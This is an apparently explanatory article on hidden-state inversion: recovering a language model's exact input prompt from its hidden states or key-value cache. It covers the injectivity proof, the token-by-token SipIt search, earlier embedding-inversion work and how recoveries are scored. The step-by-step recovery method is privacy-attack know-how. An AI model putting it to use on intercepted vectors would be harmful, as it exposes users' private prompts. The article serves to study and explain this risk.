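# Recovering a transformer's input tokens exactly from its hidden states by gradient search, and what it costs

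## Tokens, hidden states and the recovery problem

Hidden-state inversion is the task of recovering a language model's input text from the vectors the model computed while processing it. Each vector is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that looks nothing like writing. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) notes that system designers therefore tend to treat the vectors as a privacy boundary, keeping the text local and sending only the vectors elsewhere. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for the usual kind of model, the vectors almost surely determine the text, and presents an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers it token by token. The attack requires the model's weights, a copy of the vectors and computing time.

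### From a prompt to a matrix of numbers

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. Decoder-only transformers, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's Llama, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are units of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary, V, of size |V|. Common words are usually one token each, so "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" becomes eight tokens, while a rare word is split into several. GPT-2, a 2019 model often used to test inversion because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama-3 has more than 120,000.

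Every token has an identifying number, which the model uses to look up one row in a table of |V| rows and d columns. That row is the token's embedding. The value of d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. The word "the" occurs twice in the example prompt and has the same embedding both times.

The eight embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 32 in the Llama model. The model also mixes in information about word order. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position take in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. A hidden state is the vector that a layer outputs at one position. In the smallest GPT-2, eight tokens and 12 layers give 96 hidden states of 768 numbers each. The two occurrences of "the" now have different vectors because different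 words precede them. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the whole computation in about 50 lines of pseudocode.

The attention step matters most for inversion. From the vector $x_t$ that enters at position t, the model computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, each by multiplying $x_t$ with a weight matrix. It compares the query with the keys, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights:

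$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_t = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{tj}\,v_j\Big) W_o$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector and $W_o$ is another weight matrix. Both sums stop at $t$ because the attention is causal, meaning that position $t$ uses only tokens 1 to $t$.

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) illustrates the consequence with two prompts. One is the dog sentence above, and the other differs only at the fourth token, which is "cat" instead of "dog". At positions 1 to 3, their hidden states are the same in every layer because the tokens those positions depend on are the same. From position 4 onwards the hidden states differ, even at "floor", where the word is the same in both prompts.

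The tokens before position t are its prefix. The hidden state at t depends on the prefix and the token at t, so anyone who knows the prefix has only one token left to find.

Causal attention also makes the key-value cache possible. When the model adds a ninth token, the keys and values of the first eight do not change. A server can keep them in memory and compute only the new token's query, key and value instead of reprocessing the whole conversation at every step. The cache holds keys and values for every position at every layer, so it grows in proportion to the length of the text.

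### Gradients, and why tokens do not have them

During training, software works out how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The list of those rates of change is the gradient. The same calculus applies to the input. An attacker can hold every weight fixed, put a freely adjustable vector $e$ in place of an unknown token's embedding, run the model, and measure how far the resulting hidden state $h(e)$ lies from the observed one, $h^*$:

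$$\mathcal{L}(e) = \lVert h(e) - h^* \rVert_2^2, \qquad e \leftarrow e - \eta\,\nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e)$$

The vector $e$ is a proxy embedding. The gradient $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ has d entries, one for each coordinate of $e$, and the small number $\eta$ sets the step size. After many steps the distance should be small, though the search can get stuck at a point where every small move increases the distance.

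Gradient search can't adjust tokens directly in small steps, because a token's number is only a label. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello" is token 7592 and "world" is token 2088. Token 4840 is halfway between them on the list, but there is no reason for it to be between them in meaning or any other respect. Since a token can't be changed slightly, there is no rate of change to compute.

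Moving the proxy embedding avoids this problem, but the search will almost never stop exactly on the embedding of a real token. The space of 768-number vectors is continuous, and only 50,257 points in it are embeddings of GPT-2 tokens. The method must then convert the end point to a token, for instance by taking the nearest embedding, which may belong to the wrong token.

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, used a different relaxation. They gave each position a list $z$ of |V| adjustable scores, one for every word in the vocabulary, and fed the model a weighted average of all the word vectors:

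$$\hat{v} = E^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

where $E$ is the table of word vectors and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 pushes most of the weight onto a single word. The gradient now runs to the scores, and the highest score at the end names the word. This keeps the input to mixtures of real word vectors, but each position has |V| numbers to adjust where a proxy embedding has d.

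### The problem, and what the attacker holds

Let $s = \langle s_1, \dots, s_T \rangle$ be a prompt of T tokens, and let $H^{(l)}(s)$ be the T by d matrix whose row t is the hidden state at position t after layer l. The attacker has the model's weights (including the embedding table), its tokenizer, the layer number l and an observed matrix $\hat{H} = H^{(l)}(s)$, and must find $s$. The number of rows in $\hat{H}$ gives the prompt's length. Computers round their arithmetic, so in practice a search accepts a match within a small tolerance ε.

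Trying every prompt is infeasible because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. The problem has a single right answer only if the map from prompts to hidden-state matrices is injective, meaning that no two prompts give the same matrix. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this holds for almost all settings of the weights.

The difficulty of the search depends a lot on which vectors the attacker has. SipIt assumes the attacker has the hidden states of all positions at one layer. Słowikowski and Majewski assume the same, using the last layer. The attacker can then recover the tokens from left to right, because the hidden state at position 1 depends only on the first token, and once that token is known, the second token is the only unknown that affects the hidden state at position 2.

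With a key-value cache, the attacker has keys and values instead of hidden states, but each still belongs to one position, so the attacker can still work from left to right. A value is the vector $x_t$ that entered the attention step multiplied by a matrix, $v_t = x_t W_v$. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that an attacker who knows $W_v$ can recover $x_t$ if the matrix is square and invertible, as in the first Llama models. At the first layer, $x_t$ leads directly to the token embeddings; at deeper layers, it is another hidden state that the attacker still has to invert. Llama-3, Qwen and DeepSeek models use kinds of attention that map $x_t$ to a shorter vector, so no unique inverse exists. An attacker can still run a guessed token through the model and compare the resulting keys with the stolen ones.

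In the most limited case, the attacker has only the hidden state at the last position, one vector of d numbers for the whole prompt. The injectivity theorem covers this vector too, but the attacker has no earlier rows to solve first, and Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) starts from a single state of 2,048 numbers and tries to recover the prompt's meaning rather than its exact tokens.

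### Where such vectors are stored or sent

Other parties can receive hidden states when inference is split across machines. A phone or laptop runs the first layers and sends the hidden states to a server, or several servers each hold part of a model too large for any one of them. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems and notes that in one of them, PETAL, each server must know the full weights to choose which layers to run. Such a server already has the weights and receives the T by d matrix as part of its normal work. Safety monitoring can also expose hidden states. Those from deep layers are good indicators of factual errors and of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so an operator may pass them to an outside auditor. Luo and colleagues report that services usually encrypt the traffic between user and model but almost always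 move and store the key-value cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the service too much. Even services that run the model inside protected hardware may keep the cache outside it. Both papers assume an adversary who already has a legitimate place in the system, such as the provider itself or a server that follows the protocol and keeps a copy. This assumes less than a break-in would, but it excludes an ordinary user who sees only the model's replies.

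### Earlier work on sentence embeddings

The question first came up for sentence embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole passage and are stored in large databases by search systems. Two common ways to make such a vector are to average the hidden states over all positions and to take the last hidden state. With the second method, recovering the text is closely related to the last-position case. In 2020 Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of the words in short texts, as an unordered set, and left the recovery of exact sequences open. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, trained a text generator to turn the vector into a coherent sentence, similar to the original but not necessarily identical.

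In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) got much closer to the exact wording. Their method, Vec2Text, trains one network to guess a text from the vector. It then embeds the guess, compares the result with the original vector, and uses a second network to correct the text, repeating this for up to 50 rounds. It has to query the embedding model but doesn't need its gradients. It recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 61% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages averaging 81.

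In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran Vec2Text on newer commercial embedding models. Vec2Text's best result was 47.4%, on short questions about health. They allowed at most five rounds of correction and left out the wider search that had produced the earlier 92%, so the lower figure is poor evidence that newer embeddings are safer.

Work in this area has usually accepted approximate recovery. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study of Vec2Text, defines success as producing a text approximately equal to the original. With hidden states from every position, exact recovery is a realistic goal, and the choice of success measure starts to matter.

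### Measuring a recovery

Exact match is the share of prompts recovered with every token right. Token accuracy is the share of positions with the right token. Similarity scores give partial credit for close text. Słowikowski and Majewski use one from Python's standard library, SequenceMatcher, which counts the characters in matching stretches of the original and recovered texts, doubles the count and divides by the texts' combined length.

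Suppose the prompt is "The nurse moved the patient to ward six on Monday", ten words and ten tokens.

| Recovered text | Token accuracy | Exact match | SequenceMatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse moved the patient to ward six on Monday | 100% | yes | 1.00 |
| The nurse moved a patient to ward six on Monday | 90% | no | 0.96 |
| The nurse moved the patient to ward ten on Monday | 90% | no | 0.94 |

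Token accuracy alone says little about how many prompts an attack recovers exactly. Suppose an attack on a hundred ten-token prompts has 90% token accuracy. Its exact match is zero if it gets one token wrong in every prompt, but 90% if it gets every token wrong in ten prompts and recovers the rest perfectly. If errors were independent at each position, exact match would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The gap between the two measures widens with prompt length. At 99% token accuracy, independent errors would leave only 37% of 100-token prompts intact.

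Real results show the same gap. On the 32-token passages, Vec2Text without its wider search had a token F1 of 97 out of 100 but an exact match of 40.6%. Token F1 measures the overlap between the recovered and true tokens and ignores their order, so a sentence with the right tokens in the wrong order can score 100. Dong and colleagues also report token F1, along with a score for similarity of meaning. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the two texts, is a looser measure still. In the tests by Elaasar and Lopes, it stayed above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose, including a case where exact match was 11.1%. Their exact match is also slightly loose, since it ignores capital letters and surrounding spaces.

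None of these scores separates a harmless error from a serious one. In the table, replacing "the patient" with "a patient" is harmless, while "ward ten" sends the nurse to the wrong place, yet their SequenceMatcher scores differ by only 0.02. The errors that Słowikowski and Majewski found were mostly harmless, and the most common involved "the", "and", "of" and the comma. They conclude that exact match understates the privacy risk, because a recovery that misses a comma may still contain every name and figure in the prompt.

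## Why hidden states determine the input

Most parts of a transformer can turn two different vectors into the same one, which seems to rule out exact recovery. Layer normalisation, which is applied before the attention and feed-forward parts, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same result. Attention averages values, and the average of 2 and 4 is also the average of 1 and 5. The activation function, which the feed-forward network applies to each number, usually gives the same output for some different inputs. As its input falls below zero, GPT-2's activation function, GELU, drops to about −0.17 and then rises back towards zero, so every output between −0.17 and zero comes from two different inputs. Each part of a layer also adds its output to its input, and the two can cancel.

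All of these examples use freely chosen vectors, but a language model receives tokens, and there are only finitely many prompts. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about $10^{4814}$ prompts. The model maps each prompt to a point in a continuous space, and two prompts collide only if they map to exactly the same point.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this almost never happens, even in the last hidden state alone. Write θ for the list of all the model's weights and $r(s;\theta)$ for the hidden state at the last position of prompt $s$ after the last layer. The theorem concerns a decoder-only transformer with at least one attention head per layer, hidden states of at least four numbers, a smooth activation function, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length K. Draw the initial weights from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so that no single value has a positive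 probability. Then train for any finite number N of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_N) \neq r(s';\theta_N)$$

for all prompts of at most K tokens. The probability is over the random initial weights and has nothing to do with which prompts people type. For a model outside the exceptional set, no two prompts collide at all.

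### Zero everywhere or almost nowhere

Fix two different prompts and let the weights vary. The squared distance between the two last hidden states,

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert_2^2,$$

is zero exactly when the prompts collide. The first step of the proof is to show that $h$ is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series, like a polynomial that may have infinitely many terms. The exponential function is an example, with $e^x = 1 + x + x^2/2 + \dots$

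Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients when the denominator is never zero, so it is enough to check each part of the network. Looking up an embedding and multiplying by a matrix are polynomial operations. Softmax divides an exponential by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive. Layer normalisation divides by the square root of the variance plus a small positive constant, so it never divides by zero. GELU is built from an integral of an exponential, which is also analytic. The transformer is a finite composition of these operations, so $h$ is analytic in the weights.

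An analytic function of one variable can't be zero on even a short interval unless it is zero everywhere. On such an interval all its derivatives would be zero, so its power series there would have only zero coefficients, and the zeros would extend along the whole line. The function $\sin x$ has infinitely many zeros, but they are separate points with a total length of zero. Suppose a model had a single weight $\theta$, and two prompts gave the hidden states $\theta$ and $\theta^2$. The squared distance between them, $h(\theta) = (\theta^2 - \theta)^2$, is zero only at 0 and 1, so a weight drawn from a Gaussian has probability zero of making the two hidden states equal.

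ReLU, an older activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is by contrast zero on half the number line and positive on the other half. Even a function with derivatives of every order can be zero on half the line and positive on the rest. One example is the function that equals $e^{-1/x}$ for positive $x$ and zero for all other $x$.

The same is true with many weights. Either $h$ is zero for every setting of the weights, or the settings where it is zero form a set of measure zero, which means that boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover them. With two weights, such a set typically looks like a few curves in a plane.

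### A setting that separates any two prompts

It remains to show that $h$ isn't zero everywhere. One setting of the weights with $h > 0$ is enough, even if it doesn't resemble a working model.

If every weight in the layers is zero, attention and the feed-forward network contribute nothing, so each layer passes its input on unchanged. The last hidden state is then the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position. If the two prompts end in different tokens, giving those tokens different embeddings makes the last hidden states differ. If the prompts end in the same token but have different lengths, giving the two final positions different vectors has the same effect.

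The harder case is a pair of prompts with the same length and the same last token, such as "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and its version with "cat". They differ at position 4 and both end in "floor" at position 8. The proof builds a single attention head that carries the difference from position 4 to position 8:

1. Choose three perpendicular vectors e, p and q of length 1, each with entries that sum to zero, so that layer normalisation only rescales them. Such vectors exist only in four or more dimensions, hence the condition in the theorem.
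2. Give "dog" and "floor" the embedding e, and every other token, including "cat", the embedding zero. Add p at position 4 and q at position 8.
3. Set the head's weights so that queries respond to e, keys respond to p, and values respond to e. At position 8, the query is nonzero because "floor" has the embedding e. The only nonzero key is at position 4.
4. Scale up the query and key weights until position 4 receives at least a share $1-\delta$ of the attention. The value there is nonzero for "dog" and zero for "cat".

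The head's outputs for the two prompts then differ by at least

$$(1-\delta)\,c_{ep} - 2\delta\,c_e,$$

where $c_{ep}$ and $c_e$ are the factors by which layer normalisation rescales e + p and e. This is positive for any δ below about 0.26, so three quarters of the attention is enough. The later layers have zero weights and pass the difference on to the last hidden state.

The construction as printed has a small gap. If the second sentence were "Look at the floor sitting on the floor", its token at position 4 would also have the embedding e, so the construction would not distinguish it from the dog sentence. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this.

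Every pair of prompts therefore has a collision set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and randomly drawn initial weights avoid it with probability one. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, reorganises the argument layer by layer and adds that, because there are finitely many prompts, the collision-free weight settings form an open set. This means a small enough change to the weights of a collision-free model can't create a collision.

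### Why gradient descent does not undo it

Training doesn't pick weights at random, so in principle it could move every model towards a collision. For a single weight θ with training loss $\theta^2/2$, a gradient step of size η replaces θ with $\theta - \eta\theta$. With η = 1, every starting point lands on 0 after one step, so if 0 were a collision setting, every trained model would have a collision. With η = 1/2, the step halves the length of every interval, so no interval shrinks to a point.

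To show that real training resembles the second case, the proof tracks absolute continuity. The distribution of a random θ is absolutely continuous if every set of measure zero has probability zero, or equivalently, if the distribution has a density. The initial weights have this property by assumption. If each training step preserves it, the trained weights still have probability zero of lying in the collision set.

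One gradient step is the map $\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where L is the loss on the current training example. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the step stretches or shrinks a small region around θ, with zero meaning that it flattens the region. The determinant is itself an analytic function of the weights, so the dichotomy applies a second time. It is enough to find one setting where the determinant isn't zero. Nikolaou and colleagues use the setting where all weights are zero and obtain

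$$\det D\phi(0) = \left(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2\right)^d,$$

where $w$ is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution for the next token. The length of $w$ is always below 1, so any step size below 1 makes the determinant positive. The limit on step sizes comes from this calculation and is a generous one. Learning rates for language models are usually far below 0.01, and even a larger step size would cause trouble at this setting only if it equalled exactly $1/\lVert w \rVert_2$.

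The settings where a step flattens space therefore have measure zero. Around every other setting, the inverse function theorem guarantees a small patch on which the step is a smooth one-to-one change of coordinates. Countably many of these patches cover all these other settings. Within each patch, the settings that the step sends into a given set of measure zero also have measure zero. Combining the patches proves the result for one step, and repeating the argument proves it for N steps. The argument also holds when each step uses a batch of examples, whichever examples the batch contains.

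N must be finite. In the one-weight example with η = 1/2, a weight that starts away from 0 never reaches it but gets arbitrarily close. Training could similarly bring a model very near a collision. The theorem gives no minimum distance, so whether trained models keep prompts well apart has to be measured.

The result extends from the last hidden state to those at every layer and position. The first l layers of a model form a smaller transformer, and because attention is causal, the hidden state at position t is the last hidden state of the prompt cut off after t tokens. SipIt relies on the easiest case, where the prefix is known and the candidate prompts differ only in their last token. Setting the layers' weights to zero is then enough to give them different hidden states, so the proof doesn't need the construction with the attention head.

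### How real models differ from the model in the proof

The paper's appendix exactly defines a model with layer normalisation, a learned vector for each position, separate embedding tables for input and output, and a feed-forward network that uses all its weights for every token. Few recent models match this definition in every respect, and some of the differences matter more than others.

The activation function is the premise that Nikolaou and colleagues check most thoroughly. They list 18 models, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek. All 18 use GELU, a similar function called SiLU, or a variant that multiplies one of these by a second signal, and they prove that all of these are analytic. The theorem doesn't cover models with ReLU, which isn't analytic, but such a model may still give every prompt a different hidden state, for instance because each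 layer adds its input to its output. The conclusion in an explainer on the Lozeve blog that such a model "will not be injective" therefore doesn't follow. Von Strauss expects that a related branch of mathematics could handle ReLU, but doesn't develop the idea.

The survey leaves out that seven of the 18 models are mixture-of-experts models: Mixtral, Grok-1, GPT-OSS, two of the Qwen models and both DeepSeek models. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores a number of separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token only to the k experts with the highest scores. A tiny change in the weights can change which experts are chosen, and then the output jumps. A function with jumps isn't analytic, so the proof does not cover these seven models, although their activation functions pass the test. Within a region of weight space where the choice of experts stays the same,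 the output is still analytic in the weights. A repaired proof could treat each region separately, but it would need a separating setting in every region, and the paper provides only one for the whole space.

The way many models encode position causes a more definite failure. Llama and many other recent models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position but leave the values unchanged. These models add no position vectors to the token embeddings, so if a prompt is one token repeated, every position has the same value vector in the first layer. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so all positions leave the first layer with the same hidden state, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The last hidden state is therefore identical whether the token occurs once or fifty times, whatever the model's weights are.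 For these pairs of prompts $h$ is zero everywhere, which is the case of the dichotomy where the prompts collide for all weights. Von Strauss's general theorem allows for this by requiring that no pair of prompts does so.

In practice, this failure affects few cases. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special start token before the text, so the prompt no longer consists of a single repeated token. An attacker who has the hidden states at all positions can also tell such prompts apart, because the number of hidden states gives the prompt's length. The easy case of the proof, where two prompts differ in their last token, still holds because it needs no position information.

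GPT-2, the main test model for SipIt, ties its embeddings, meaning it uses the same table for input embeddings and for converting the final hidden state into token probabilities. The proof assumes two separate tables, but tying them has little effect on it. The last hidden state doesn't depend on the output table, so the argument for the initial weights is unchanged. The determinant at the all-zero setting is also the same, because near that setting the token scores are still approximately the embedding table multiplied by one other vector of weights.

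The proof assumes that the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, but in common software they aren't. The software draws the large weight matrices at random but sets biases to exactly 0 and the scales in layer normalisation to exactly 1, so the distribution has no density over the full set of weights. The argument for the initial model is easy to adapt, since the separating settings work with these values. The argument for training is harder to adapt because it follows a density from one step to the next, and here there is none to start with. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the fixed weights would give the distribution a density.

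Most language models also train with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to scale each weight's step. Nikolaou and colleagues prove their result only for gradient descent and its mini-batch versions. Von Strauss lists Adam among the optimisers covered because its updates supposedly have the form $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, but they don't. Extending the result to Adam seems plausible, since Adam's first step moves almost every weight up or down by nearly the same fixed amount, which shifts regions of weight space without flattening them. Von Strauss explicitly excludes low-precision updates and clipping, which caps large gradients and is routine in training large models.

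The largest gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem assumes real-valued weights, while computers store weights with finite precision. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, so the set of all models a computer can store is finite and has measure zero. Because the theorem allows exceptions of measure zero, it strictly implies nothing about any particular file of weights. Rounding during the computation can also merge hidden states that differ in exact arithmetic. Von Strauss found a small number of collisions after rounding the hidden states of Llama-3 and Qwen models to 4 bits, and none at 8 bits. The theorem is best taken as a reason to expect no collisions in a real model, but this still has to be tested.

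### Collisions by construction

Anyone who can edit the weights can create a collision. The simplest way, which Nikolaou and colleagues describe, is to give two tokens the same embedding. Two prompts that differ only in which of those tokens they use then have identical hidden states at every position and layer. Another way is to make two position vectors equal and adjust the other weights to suppress the remaining signs of word order.

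The paper argues that such cases require deliberate engineering. That is reasonable for tokens that start with random embeddings and occur often in the training data, but less so for tokens the model rarely sees. Vocabularies often contain reserved tokens that never occur in training. If the input table is separate from the output table, the embedding of such a token receives no gradient and keeps its initial value. Software that fills all the unused rows with zeros therefore creates an unintended collision. The same happens if a developer adds several tokens to a finished model and starts them all from the average of the existing embeddings. Random starting values avoid exact duplicates, but weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, would pull the untouched rows towards zero, and low-precision storage could eventually round them to the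 same numbers.

An attacker with the weights can search the embedding table for duplicate rows. Duplicates would usually have little effect on recovery. If two reserved tokens share an embedding, the attacker can't tell which of them a prompt contained, but can still recover the rest of the prompt.

### Two related theorems

Nikolaou and colleagues compare their result with two others from 2025. One is in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, where Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights are almost surely injective as maps from a prompt to the whole matrix of hidden states. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, that proof shows that if two prompts differ at position t, their hidden states at position t differ as well. For the dog and cat sentences, it rules out identical hidden states at position 4, but not at position 8, where both sentences have "floor".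 It also doesn't cover training. The newer theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues covers both position 8 and training. An attacker who has the whole matrix benefits mainly from the extension to training.

The second result, by Jiang and Haghtalab in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, is that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output vector comes from at least one input. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, even though a surjective map might seem likely to send many inputs to the same output. Surjectivity here concerns all possible input vectors, a continuous set, whereas the injectivity theorem concerns only vectors that come from real tokens.

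The function $f(x) = x^3 - x$ reaches every real number, but it isn't injective on the whole line because it sends −1, 0 and 1 all to 0. It is injective on the three inputs 0.3, 2 and 5, which it sends to −0.273, 6 and 120. Similarly, many artificial inputs may lead to a given hidden state, but at most one prompt does. Gradient search can therefore find a proxy embedding that reproduces the observed hidden state without being close to any token's embedding.

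### What injectivity means for interpretability and privacy

Different prompts can produce the same answer even when their hidden states differ, because many hidden states can lead to the same next word. The theorem concerns hidden states, so it isn't contradicted by the chatbot screenshots that, according to the Lozeve explainer, thousands of people posted on X when the paper appeared. The screenshots supposedly disproved the paper by showing different prompts with the same answer. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this directly with 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia, each followed by "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" every time, yet no two of the last hidden states were the same in any of the three models they tried.

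A better objection is that the theorem is true but may not mean much, because almost any map from a finite set into a continuous space is injective. If every possible prompt were assigned a random vector, with no neural network involved, then with probability one no two vectors would be equal. A single random number per prompt would work just as well. The Lozeve explainer makes a mild version of this point, noting that collisions would be surprising when the space of outputs is so much larger than the set of inputs. Von Strauss also stresses that the result depends on the number of prompts being finite.

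The objection is strongest against the paper's claims about interpretability, the study of what a model's internal vectors represent. Researchers in this field often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, missing information can't be the reason, and in exact arithmetic they are right. Suppose a probe can't recover the ward number in a nurse's message from the last hidden state. The theorem rules out the possibility that the network discarded the number, so the hidden state must contain it in a form that the probe can't extract.

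But the theorem removes that explanation for every property of every prompt, in a network with random weights as well as a trained one. It doesn't distinguish information the model uses from a trace in the tenth decimal place. To find out whether the model uses the ward number, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. The paper's claim that injectivity gives "a sound foundation" for probing and causal analysis is therefore too strong. Injectivity guarantees only that the information is present, which would be just as true of the random vectors.

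The theorem challenges one account of how networks learn, associated with a 2017 paper by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in which successive layers discard details of the input that the task doesn't require. An injective network discards nothing in exact arithmetic, so learning would have to consist of rearranging the information. Nikolaou and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence for this from GPT-2. They took 100 prompts and extended each with 1,000 different tokens. With depth, the resulting hidden states moved further apart but became simpler in shape, as their intrinsic dimension (roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary) fell from about 21 to 16. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from 100 prompts and one small model.

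In 2024 the data-protection commissioner of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper that a language model's weights aren't personal data, because training turns the original text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument is about training data and doesn't cover the hidden states a model computes from a user's prompt. They conclude that a system that stores, caches or sends hidden states is in effect handling the user's exact words, and that the same legal duties should apply to hidden states as to the text itself.

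Injectivity alone wouldn't justify that conclusion. Encryption is injective too, since otherwise nobody could decrypt the message, but an encrypted message is unreadable without the key. The test in European data-protection law is whether someone has means reasonably likely to be used to identify a person, taking cost and time into account. SipIt supports the conclusion because it recovers the text in practice. The model's weights act as the key to the hidden states, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. It is therefore reasonable to treat stored hidden states like the text itself when they cover every position. The case is weaker when the weights are secret or when a system keeps only the last hidden state.

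## Recovering one token at a time by checking candidates

The injectivity theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits a given set of hidden states, but it gives no method for finding that prompt. SipIt and the methods most like it find it by trial. An attacker who knows the tokens before position t runs a candidate for the next token through the model, compares the resulting hidden state with the observed one, and tries another candidate if the two differ. Because attention is causal, the attacker can test each token without knowing the later ones. Recovering a 20-token GPT-2 prompt takes at most about a million trials, although there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of that length.

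### The one-step map and the check

Write π for the prefix and π ⊕ v for the prefix followed by the token v. With π fixed, the one-step map sends each candidate to the hidden state it would produce at position t:

$$F_\pi(v) = h_t(\pi \oplus v), \qquad v \in V$$

The map has only |V| possible inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that it is injective with probability one, so its |V| outputs are all different. The smallest distance between any two outputs is the margin for that prefix, $\Delta_\pi$.

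To check a candidate v, the attacker runs π ⊕ v through the first l layers and accepts v if

$$\lVert F_\pi(v) - \hat{h}_t \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat{h}_t$ is row t of the observed matrix. The tolerance ε allows for rounding errors and could be zero in exact arithmetic.

The attacker also needs an ordering, which is a rule for choosing the next candidate. The rule can use anything the attacker knows, including the prefix, the observed hidden state and the candidates that have already failed. Its only obligations are to propose no token twice at the same position and to continue, if necessary, until it has proposed the whole vocabulary. The full procedure is then:

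1. Start with an empty prefix and the first row of the observed matrix.
2. Take the next candidate from the ordering and check it.
3. If it fails, repeat step 2. If it passes, add it to the prefix and move to the next row.
4. Stop after the last row.

### An example with three tokens

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a vocabulary of a, b and c and the prompt "a b". Suppose a toy model produces the following two-number hidden states. Each row of the table is a one-step map.

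| Prefix | Next token a | Next token b | Next token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 1) |
| a | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (4, 1) |
| c | (2, 2) | (1, 4) | (5, 2) |

The attacker observes (1, 0) at position 1 and (0, 3) at position 2, uses a tolerance of 0.1, and always tries the tokens in the order c, a, b. At position 1, c gives (3, 1), which is 2.24 away from the observed vector, so it fails. The next candidate, a, gives (1, 0) and passes.

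The prefix is now "a", so the second row of the table applies. Candidates "c" and "a" give (4, 1) and (1, 1), and both fail. The last candidate, "b", gives (0, 3) and passes. The attacker has recovered "a b" after five checks, out of a possible six.

With so few tokens, trying all nine two-token prompts would take only slightly longer. The procedure is faster because its maximum number of checks is the sum of the candidates at each position rather than their product. For a ten-token prompt from this vocabulary, it needs at most 30 checks, while trying every prompt could take 59,049.

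### Why the procedure is correct

Assume that the observed hidden states are exact and that ε is smaller than the margin at every prefix of the true prompt. Such an ε exists because the prompt has finitely many prefixes and every margin is positive. The proof is by induction on the number of tokens recovered.

Before the first step, the recovered prefix is empty and therefore correct. Now suppose the first t − 1 tokens are correct. The true token $s_t$ then reproduces the observed hidden state exactly, so its distance is zero and it passes the check. Every other token produces a hidden state at least $\Delta_\pi$ away, which is more than ε, so it fails. The ordering includes every token, so the attacker reaches $s_t$ after at most |V| checks and rejects every token before it. The first t tokens are therefore correct, and after T steps the attacker has recovered the whole prompt.

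With at most |V| checks at each of T positions, the total is at most T|V|, which is the bound Nikolaou and colleagues prove for SipIt. The bound is on the number of checks, not the running time, and each check takes longer in a larger model.

The proof requires that the check accept only the true token and that the enumeration include every token in the vocabulary, but the order of the candidates doesn't matter. If the right token came last at every position, the procedure would still recover the prompt, after exactly T|V| checks. Recovery would not be guaranteed if the enumeration left out half the vocabulary, even if it usually proposed the right token first. SipIt's use of gradients to order the candidates therefore affects its speed but not its correctness.

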